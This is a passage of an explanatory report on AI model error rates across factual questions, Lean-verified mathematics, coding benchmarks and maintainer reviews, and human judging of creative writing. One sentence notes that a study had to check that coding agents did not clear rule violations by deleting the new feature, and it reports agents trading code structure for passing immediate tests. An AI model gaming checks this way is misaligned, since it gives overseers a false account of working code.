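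Models were less accurate on harder questions, but they also made errors on the easiest ones. The one exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. Newer models also abstained less, and they gave wrong answers in many cases where earlier models had not answered. People who checked the responses often accepted wrong ones, even on easy questions, though they did well on easy additions and many anagrams.

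Some of the tasks weren't very easy. Naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto had a difficulty of 92 out of 100, so errors on the city task are weak evidence of how models do on questions that everyone can answer.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of similar failures by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024. They describe these examples as anecdotal and don't provide an error rate.

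By late 2026, errors on easy questions had become much rarer. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the single-try error rate fell from 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.7% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Neither model was on the panel of seven that had to fail each question or variant for it to be included. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes on 98.3% of the mathematical and algorithmic families. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models were more consistent on tasks they could solve, on every benchmark except one about health. On three of the benchmarks, though, the gains were mostly on harder tasks, much like GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5.

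A good score on a sample cannot prove that a level of difficulty is free of errors. Even if a model answers 300 questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1%. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the zero-error horizon:

ZEH = max{n : Tₙ ⊆ C}

Here Tₙ is the set of all problems up to size n, and C is the set of problems the model answers correctly. For multiplication, a horizon of 12 means the model gets every product up to 12 × 12 right and at least one involving 13 wrong. Measuring the horizon requires testing every problem, so there is no sampling uncertainty, but the result holds only for one model and one wording of the prompt.

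### Two scales of difficulty

Within one kind of task, questions that are harder for people are usually harder for models too. In the 2024 study, models were less accurate on longer anagrams and bigger sums. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models averaged 60% on beginner questions from a French trivia set, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones.

But on the models' weak topics, their accuracy was close to random guessing at every level, even beginner. By contrast, five French speakers who answered questions from the same set did gradually worse from beginner to expert level. The paper suggests that how hard a topic is for the models depends on how much training text covers it, which would agree with the evidence on rare facts.

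The questions a model finds hard can also become less similar to those people find hard as the model improves. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained a simple predictor to estimate a model's success from its internal activity before it starts to answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the predicted difficulty and the student-based ratings fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort.

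The kinds of task that people find harder can be easier for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people scored 76% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 84% on visual ones, while models scored 98% and 83%. Across 19 subcategories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which models often failed to do.

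The exact correlation is not very reliable, because people answered all 315 original questions while the 18 models answered only the 136 that were kept, and because choosing questions that look easy but that models get wrong can itself distort the relation. However, the five models used to write the exam showed the same order of broad categories on all 315 questions, so the reversal doesn't come from comparing different sets of questions.

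### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check a proof by hand. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

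In September, OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had fully formulated its results in Lean.

In the same month that Claude helped prove a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years, Claude Fable 5.2 failed 6.6% of its attempts at questions that most people can answer in about a minute. How hard people find a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it, and a model that makes elementary mistakes can sometimes do technical work.

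The proof is one success that became famous because it succeeded, so it doesn't give an error rate for research mathematics. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt led to a new result on a related question. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the work, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

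Lean also makes failed attempts matter much less, because it rejects any proof with a faulty step. A model with a 99.9% chance of failing on each independent attempt at a theorem has a 99.3% chance of proving it at least once in 5,000 attempts. If *Humanity's First Exam* required only one correct response in 16 tries, the 11 best models would score 100%. Models very probably still fail more often per attempt on open problems in mathematics than on counting mugs, but Lean catches the failed proofs, whereas somebody has to check the picture to catch a wrong count.

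## Programming: from short functions to design decisions

Tests automatically reject faulty programs, much as Lean rejects faulty mathematical proofs, but they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. Researchers can therefore measure error rates fairly well for short functions, but much less well for decisions about how to structure a program.

### Short functions

A function is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, has 164 tasks that each require a short Python function, with an average of 7.7 tests per task. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines 557 incorrect solutions to these tasks by six models from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 failed 18 of the tasks (11%), and the weakest model, InCoder, failed 144 (88%). Most of the incorrect programs ran without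 crashing. The errors usually stretched over several lines, so fixing them often meant restructuring the function.

By reading the code, the team also found 19 wrong solutions that had passed every test. One was a function GPT-3.5 wrote to convert a number to another base, such as binary. Given zero, it returned an empty string instead of "0", but no test used zero as an input.

Newer models make few errors on tasks like these. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) tested 15 models on 602 hand-written Python problems. The best model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, scored 93.8% on beginner problems, 94.7% on intermediate ones and 82.8% on advanced ones. Programs earned partial credit for each test they passed, so the share with at least one fault may be higher than these scores suggest. GPT-4.1 scored 91.4% on single functions and 89.0% on classes, which bundle data with the functions that use it,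 while the gap for Claude Opus 4 was ten points.

Language models still fail at many harder programming puzzles. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (Jha and Jha, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, on 315 problems from the contest site Codeforces, split equally among seven types of algorithm and three levels of difficulty. The model had one try at each problem and had to write a plan and a proof before the code. It failed 9% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 71% of the hard ones. Its failure rate varied much less between types of algorithm, from 31% to 40%, so within programming too, knowing the type of problem helps little in predicting an error.

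The study also included GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which failed 199 of the problems. In 183 of those failures (92.0%), the program finished within the time limit but printed a wrong answer. The same happened in 80 of Sonnet's 115 failures (69.6%). Another 31 of Sonnet's programs were not valid Python, compared with 9 when the prompt asked for code alone. The researchers capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which left little room for a plan, a proof and a program, and ruled out the long reasoning that current models use. The failure rates on hard problems are therefore probably higher than a current model's would be in normal use. However, each program was run on at most three tests, so some of the accepted ones are probably wrong.

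### Code that depends on other code

A function in a real project usually relies on code that somebody else wrote. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) tested three models from that year, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small, on 221 Python functions from open-source projects. All three passed the tests on close to 90% of the functions that needed only Python's standard library, but on 31% to 41% of those that used other code in the same class.

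Functions that relied on their own class had the lowest pass rate, even though others relied on code elsewhere in the file or in other files, so the pass rate didn't fall steadily as dependencies spread. Some of the groups are small, with only 25 functions in the standard-library group.

Missing information probably explains much of the drop. The prompts described what the function should do but didn't include the surrounding code. Even the fullest version added only the function's name and inputs, two worked examples, a list of packages and some general instructions. A model that has to write part of a class without seeing the rest must guess the names of its data fields. Khojah and colleagues inspected a few failures and found that models had tried to import nonexistent functions from unfamiliar packages. Current coding agents can read the file, so these pass rates are a poor guide to how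 often agents fail on such functions.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, removed information on purpose. They had GPT-4 rewrite the task descriptions in HumanEval and in a second, easier benchmark so that each was incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. One original task asked for the volume of a triangular prism. The ambiguous version spoke of a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", and the model's program calculated only the area of a triangle. Five researchers checked the rewritten descriptions and corrected those that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended flaw. GPT-4's results on HumanEval were:

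| Task description | Programs that ran without crashing | Programs that failed a test or crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 26% |
| Incomplete | 98% | 55% |
| Ambiguous | 99% | 65% |
| Contradictory | 95% | 93% |

So unclear requests hardly affected whether the programs ran, but greatly increased the share that did the wrong thing. The six other models, some of them stronger than GPT-4 on the original tasks, showed the same pattern.

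The programs were checked with the tests for the original descriptions. No program can satisfy all of a description that contradicts itself, so the 93% is how often GPT-4 failed to guess what the original had asked for. A program that follows a reasonable reading of an ambiguous description also counts as a failure if the original meant something else. In many of these cases the best response would have been to ask a question, but the models were not good at noticing when one was needed. When Larbi and colleagues asked them to sort descriptions into clear and unclear, the best score was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

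### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Programmers more often change an existing project than write a function from scratch. In an open-source project, a contributor submits a set of changes, called a patch, in a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and either merge it into the project or ask for improvements. The best-known benchmark of such work is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. A patch counts as a success on the benchmark if it passes the project's tests.

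Those tests can be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI notes that contributors write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks models' results, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Much more often, the tests seem to be too lenient and pass patches that no maintainer would accept.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a small test with 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of 19 points either way. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, and judged that none could be merged without further work:

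| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only the last row has much to do with design. Documentation, tests and formatting are routine tasks that a project can list in a guide, so an agent that omits them has missed a requirement. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each patch that passed fit to merge. This is a rough guess from four patches, and none of the projects' own developers took part in the grading.

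METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had merged, and accepted 68%. After adjusting for this, METR concludes that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

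The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality. Poor quality here covers verbose code and departures from the project's standards as well as design decisions. Newer models improved on all three problems, but at different rates. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the gain was in code quality, while GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Claude models.

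The comparison with people is unequal because each agent had one attempt, while most human patches improve through several rounds of comments before being merged. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the leading agents of late 2026 probably have a lower rejection rate.

### The redundant column

In January 2026, DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, published a list of nine common failure patterns in coding agents. The group had built more than 15 applications with five tools, including Cursor and Replit, and sorted the hundreds of failures it recorded. The patterns are:

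- layouts that don't match the request
- losing track of what the user has done, such as the order of a list
- misapplied business rules
- poor management of data
- broken connections to outside services
- security holes
- repeated code
- losing track of the project's overall structure
- hidden errors

Several of these are ordinary mistakes. In one example, a shop wanted to take 10% off any order over $40, but the agent took 10% off each item over $40. Others concern design, especially repeated code and databases with redundant columns. The list has no error rates because DAPLab did not report how many attempts succeeded.

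A design decision, such as adding a redundant column, can cause an error long after the tests have passed. Suppose a model builds the library's database with two tables. The loans table has a row for each loan, with the copy, the borrower and the return date, which stays empty until the book comes back. The copies table has a row for each physical book, with a yes-or-no column called "on loan". This column is redundant, since a copy is on loan whenever it has a loan without a return date.

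The program updates both tables whenever the desk lends or takes back a book. It checks the "on loan" column before lending. Four tests lend a copy, try to lend it again, return it, and lend it to somebody else. All four pass, and they would also pass without the column if the program checked the loans table instead.

A few months later the library installs a drop box, and the librarian asks for a feature that records all of the night's returns at once. The model writes a short script that fills in the return dates. It doesn't touch the copies table, because nothing in the request mentions it. The database then contains this:

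| Event | Return date in the loans table | "On loan" in the copies table |
|---|---|---|
| Desk lends the copy | Empty | Yes |
| Desk takes it back | 3 March | No |
| Desk lends it again | Empty | Yes |
| Borrower uses the drop box | 20 March | Yes |

The book is on the shelf, but the program blocks the loan. A test that returns a book through the drop box and then lends it again will fail, and a benchmark would mark the first request correct and the second faulty. The same script would have worked without the redundant column.

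Adding one line to the script would fix the fault, but every future feature that ends a loan will need the same line. Suppose the library later adds five of these features, such as declaring a book lost or cancelling a loan made by mistake. If the model omits the line 10% of the time, independently for each feature, the chance that at least one will be faulty is 41%.

Such a column is sometimes useful. A very large library might store the status because reading one value is faster than searching millions of loans, and it could have the database keep the two tables consistent. The model's choice was bad only because the column brought no benefit and nothing kept the two tables consistent.

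### Rules that projects don't test

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether code follows such design decisions. To build their benchmark, SWE-Shield, they used a language model to extract design rules, such as which part of a program should handle an error, from discussions between the developers of six open-source projects. Two experienced programmers then checked each rule that seemed relevant to a problem in the benchmark, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 495 problems with 1,787 rules.

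The researchers ran several agents, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three model judges voted on whether each patch followed each rule. Between 33% and 50% of patches followed every rule, depending on the agent and the set of problems. Two human experts who checked 318 patches agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, so the true figures could be several points higher or lower.

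Passing the tests was a very weak sign of good design. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and it never exceeded 0.11. Full compliance also differed little between models, varying by less than 12 points among those running in the same agent software.

In Django, a popular tool for building websites, a database search sometimes returned the same item twice. A developer fixed this by adding a command that removes duplicates, and the project accepted the patch after it passed all the tests. Developers later reversed it because the command did not work properly with PostgreSQL, a database Django supports, and the problem stayed open for almost ten years until somebody found a better solution. When researchers gave the same problem to an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, it chose the command Django had already rejected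 and passed every test in SWE-bench. The tests were incomplete, since one that used PostgreSQL might have caught the fault.

### Extending the same program

In most benchmarks, an agent never has to build on its own earlier decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grow over a total of 196 stages. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files. The next four stages add, in order, two more programming languages, a more complicated kind of search, automatic corrections and another three languages. An agent that ties the first version too closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it. The agents saw each request only when they reached that stage, and they never saw the tests.

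GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, but its error rate depends heavily on which tests a stage has to pass:

| What the program must do at each stage | GPT-5.5's error rate |
|---|---|
| Pass the tests of the main new functions | 33% |
| Pass all tests of the new stage | 72% |
| Pass those and all tests from earlier stages | 85% |

Every model failed at least one test on every problem. Under the strictest rule, one unrepaired mistake in the second stage also fails every later stage, so the 85% counts some mistakes several times. These rates are far above what a user would see on ordinary requests, since the researchers had removed problems that leading agents could solve in one go.

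They also measured the structure of the code. Each function gets a "mass" based on how many separate paths there are through it and how many lines it has:

mass = paths × √lines

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 16 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. If the program's other ten functions each have 4 paths and 16 lines, their total mass is 10 × 4 × √16 = 160, so erosion is 50%. Programmers generally find it harder to change code safely when most of the logic is in a few large functions.

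Erosion rose over the stages in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function until it grew from 38 lines to 240. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 open-source Python projects, where it rose over time in 53% of cases. The agents' code also had more than twice the share of redundant or duplicated lines.

This comparison is approximate. The agents were building new programs quickly, while the projects had often been reviewed for years, and one stage of a problem may involve much more or less work than was done between two sampled versions of a project. There is also some evidence that agents do less damage to real projects. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, a 2026 paper about the guidance developers write for agents, cites a study of Java projects that found no change in the number of structural warning signs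 after the projects adopted agents.

### Why design problems remain

Failures may seem to cluster on design partly because each patch involves many design decisions. The problems in SWE-Shield have an average of 3.6 design rules each. If a model followed each rule 82% of the time, independently, only about half of its patches would follow all of them, so the error rate per decision could be far below the error rate per patch. Design is also not always the main weakness. On the harder set of problems in SWE-Shield, at least 57% of patches failed the tests, and about as many broke a design rule.

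Missing context is one plausible cause of design failures, but it doesn't explain all of them. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of how agents repair rule violations, notes that projects often write their rules only in a guide for contributors, or not at all. But when Yu and colleagues gave agents guidance on the rules for each problem, the violation rate fell by at most 6 percentage points and stayed above 30%.

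Other studies suggest that written guidance can prevent errors or add them. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a document describing the intended structure made models' code conform to it better in one experiment. In another, adding structural requirements to a task lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points. Users also contribute to some errors. Hyun, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT*, watched 36 people program with ChatGPT and traced 29 types of error to faults by the user, the model or both.

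The wording of a prompt can change a program's design even when it isn't meant to. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration that different wordings of the same task produced programs with different structures. It also cites research showing that agents make structural decisions that nobody reviews as such.

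A second explanation is that a poor design causes problems only later. *ContextCov* (2026), which describes a tool for enforcing project rules, attributes violations of a project's structure to agents optimising to complete the immediate task. The invented drop box example shows how this could happen. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents passed the tests of the main new functions at an average of 65% of stages at the start and 36% at the end. Poor early decisions could explain this fall, but so could harder requests at the end. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the final request to the same agent twice, once with its own code and once with a well-designed version of the program.

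In a weaker test, Orlanski and colleagues prompted some agents to avoid verbose and over-complicated code. This cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 49% to 21%. If eroded code had caused many of the failures, the agent should then have passed more stages, but the share it passed under the strictest rule fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Perhaps the extra instructions distracted it from the task, or the programs were too short for a cleaner structure to help. Erosion may also be the wrong measure. The library's "on loan" column would hardly change the erosion score, since it adds a little data and no complicated function. So far, there is much stronger evidence that agents write badly structured code than that this structure causes their later errors.

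The third explanation, that tests don't detect poor structure, has the best support. If it were true, we would expect only a weak association between passing tests and following design rules, which is what Yu and colleagues found. Training on code that has to pass tests would then do little to improve a model's designs, consistent with the argument from verifiability.

Tests also change which errors are left for a reviewer to find. Suppose an agent's first drafts of 100 patches contain 20 functional errors and 20 design errors. The agent runs the tests and repairs 16 of the functional errors but none of the design errors, which no test detects. Design errors now make up 20 of the remaining 24, or 83%, although the first drafts contained equal numbers of both kinds. A reviewer who sees only the finished patches could easily conclude that the model is bad at design and good at everything else.

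Other tools can detect some of the problems that tests miss. The tool in *ContextCov* maps which parts of a program use which others, and reports any connection that the project forbids. *Fixed or Deleted?* found that feedback from an external checker let cheaper agents repair such violations, though the study also had to check that agents had not removed a violation by deleting the new feature. Rules that depend on the purpose of the code are harder to automate, and *ContextCov* uses a model to judge them.

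### Differences in taste

Many supposed design errors may be matters of taste. The best evidence is that METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted. The sample had only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. Most of these disagreements seem to have been about details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being fit to merge.

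METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by the rate for human ones. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches and 68% of human ones, for example, the adjusted rate is 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. They didn't know who had written each patch, which makes the assumption more reasonable, although they may have recognised some of the human patches. Maintainers' taste can therefore explain a large part of the rejections, but probably not the gap in acceptance rates between AI and human patches.

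Reviewers also agree much more when they have a precise question to answer. In SWE-Shield, two programmers judged whether a given design rule was clear, well supported and relevant to a given problem. Their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.78. Two experts who judged whether a sample of the extracted rules was valid had a kappa of 0.74. Even labelling plain coding errors requires a shared standard. When four members of Wang and colleagues' team first sorted errors by cause, their kappa was only 0.37, because their list of causes was incomplete. It rose to 0.84 after they revised the list twice.

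Agreement that a rule applies doesn't make it a good rule. Some of SWE-Shield's rules are conventions, such as using a particular one of several equivalent ways to insert a value into text. Breaking one is an error by that project's standard, but it would make no difference to a librarian who only wants the program to work. Other failures don't depend on taste. The Django patch did not reliably remove duplicates on PostgreSQL, and a library program might refuse to lend a book that is on the shelf. None of these studies reports how many of the design problems it counted were of each kind.

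## Creative work and subjective analysis: what human judges find

Short stories and opinions can't be checked with tests, as programs can, so human judges determine their error rates, and the results often depend on which judges a study recruits.

Creative work and subjective analysis also need separate evidence. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people who didn't know who had written each story rated the models' stories about as good as the human ones. Only two of the 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration, differed significantly, and both favoured the models. But the study's model judge, as described earlier, rated stories very differently from the human raters.

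### Short stories and expert readers

Experts have been harder to please. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) compared 12 stories from *The New Yorker* with 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Ten creative-writing experts read them in groups of four, without knowing that each group had one human story and three by models. They marked each story pass or fail on a series of literary tests. The failure rates on four of the tests were:

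| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability and coherence | 78% | 67% | 44% | 8% |
| Narrative pacing | 92% | 47% | 39% | 6% |
| Scene versus exposition | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Literary devices and language | 94% | 64% | 86% | 11% |

The experts agreed only weakly about which stories passed these tests, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.27 and 0.39. Their disagreement can't easily explain such a wide gap, since the same experts passed the human stories about nine times in ten. A fairer objection is that few human writers would match *The New Yorker* either.

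In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Sally Rooney and Ernest Hemingway. Nearly all the writers had a graduate degree in creative writing or were studying for one. For each passage, they received twenty excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. They then wrote 200 to 450 words, with no time limit. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, got the same instructions.

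This produced 150 pairs of passages, each with one by a person and one by a model. Three of the writers judged each pair without knowing which was which, and none judged their own work. Five college-educated lay readers also judged each pair. The majority decided in both groups.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors. They left out the passage it would have to imitate. This gave another 90 pairs. If a model's passage counts as a failure whenever the judges preferred the quality of the human one, the error rates were:

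| Judges | Three prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay readers | 44.0% | 31.1% |

The same prompted passages had an error rate of 83% or 44%, depending on who judged them. The 44% came from lay readers and is close enough to half that they may have had no real preference.

The effect of fine-tuning is large, but its size is uncertain. The second round used one model and 30 authors, while the first used three models and 50 authors. With only 90 pairs, the 37.8% could easily be 28% or 48%, so the experts' preference for the fine-tuned model may have been slight. The task was also narrower than most creative writing. Writing a short passage whose content is set in advance doesn't test whether a model can invent or sustain a plot.

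Lay readers tended to praise passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although long sentences are a well-known feature of his style. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images served the whole piece. They also agreed with one another more, with a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 for writing quality, while the lay readers' kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.22 across both of the study's questions.

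### Why the comparisons conflict

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. In two of them, ordinary readers preferred AI writing, even though one compared it with canonical authors such as Shakespeare. Writing students rated AI and student work about equally, and literary experts preferred professional writers. So AI writing did worse with more expert judges. The human writing used for comparison also varied between these studies, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon found the same pattern for prompted models when expert and ordinary readers judged the same pairs.

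*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) compared ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition with stories of the same length that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know the origin of the stories recognised GPT-4o's as kitschy, even when they liked them better. Counting kitsch as a failure will therefore give a higher error rate than asking readers which story they enjoyed. The study used only ten stories by a 2024 model, so it can't show how large the difference is today.

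*Fabula* (2026) summarises writers' complaints about repetition, clichés, missing subtext, and moralistic, predictable endings in language models' writing. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured predictability by testing how well the rest of a story can be forecast from what has happened so far. Professional stories kept their tension almost to the end, while stories by leading models became predictable much earlier because the models resolved questions almost as soon as they raised them.

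*Spoiler Alert* also found that a popular fiction benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, misses this. Leading models' stories scored 81 to 84 points and sets of human stories scored 44 to 78, even though the human sets included *New Yorker* fiction. None of the benchmark's 22 criteria directly concerns tension.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports something similar about newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 8% on leaving a mystery unresolved, although they were strong on clarity and local consistency. The paper uses its own benchmarks to promote a rival model, which scored 32.2%. The standard also doesn't suit every story, since someone choosing a bedtime story for four-year-olds probably wants the mystery solved.

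### Similar ideas from different models

A good metaphor can still disappoint if everybody else gets the same one. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and examined 25 models in detail.

The researchers compared responses using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models even wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, though both came from the Qwen family.

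Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the responses formed one large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed this example and collected 750 new responses from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and a weaver in 13.6%, compared with 90.2% and 3.3% of 2,150 responses from the original study. There was only one dominant idea, followed by many rare ones. "Time" was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

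Their more important objection concerns what to compare the similarity scores with. Responses to unrelated requests have a typical similarity of only about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary. But two responses to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared a river metaphor with a thief metaphor, and other pairs with different ideas, the typical similarity was already about 0.7:

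| Pairs of responses to the same request | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| With different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| All pairs, in Jiang and colleagues' test of a setting meant to add variety | 61% |

The models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest. This doesn't show whether they repeat them more than people do. "Time is a river" goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they didn't use the "human" responses because they suspected that most came from AI.

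*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites research in which models often reused plot elements across several stories, while human plots rarely recurred. It also cites a finding that current models produce less variety than human writers, and that larger models are sometimes less varied than smaller ones.

Models from different companies can often be told apart by their writing, even when their ideas are similar. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), researchers had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Leading models could often name the company behind a text. Presumably, models can share a favourite metaphor and still have recognisable habits of style.

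Whether repetition is an error depends on what the user asked for. Comparing time to a river is fine if the metaphor only has to make sense, but if it must avoid the most common idea, 80.5% of the responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected fail. Users can reduce the repetition by saying what they want. When the prompt cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés, or told it to consider the most likely answer and choose another, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. However, many more responses were too unclear to classify, and the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

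### Commissioned work

Clients who pay for creative work care about more than style. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues, tests AI agents on freelance projects from 23 fields. In autumn 2025, the best agent failed to match the human professional on 97.5% of the projects.

That rate has fallen fast. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported failure rates of 84.2% for Claude Fable 5, 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 93.7% for GPT-5.5. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives the figures that Anthropic published in November, which work out at failure rates of 58.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 79% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

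Better software around the models probably accounts for some of the improvement. By the time of Fable 5, each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision.

In one of the Center for AI Safety's examples, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's design was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs looked crude up close. In another, a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge who looks only at the picture will miss this, and the Center's own AI judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did.

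These results don't divide neatly into creative and technical work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, but they could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. They were no more likely to fail at projects that took professionals longer. The Center doesn't break the scores down by field, so these examples don't show which field has the highest error rate.

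Other tests of paid work have the same limitation. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular language models scored below 25% when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested them on job tasks from more than 50 industries. That single score doesn't show whether the models did worse on creative jobs than on others.

Results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on the organisation's rubric. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) compared six models with the standard expected of an employee, and none met it.

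Most commissions also need more discussion than these tests allow. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index projects are well defined and mostly self-contained. A designer whose client keeps changing the brief has a harder job, and the 58.7% is weak evidence of how often a model would fail at it.

### When competent people disagree

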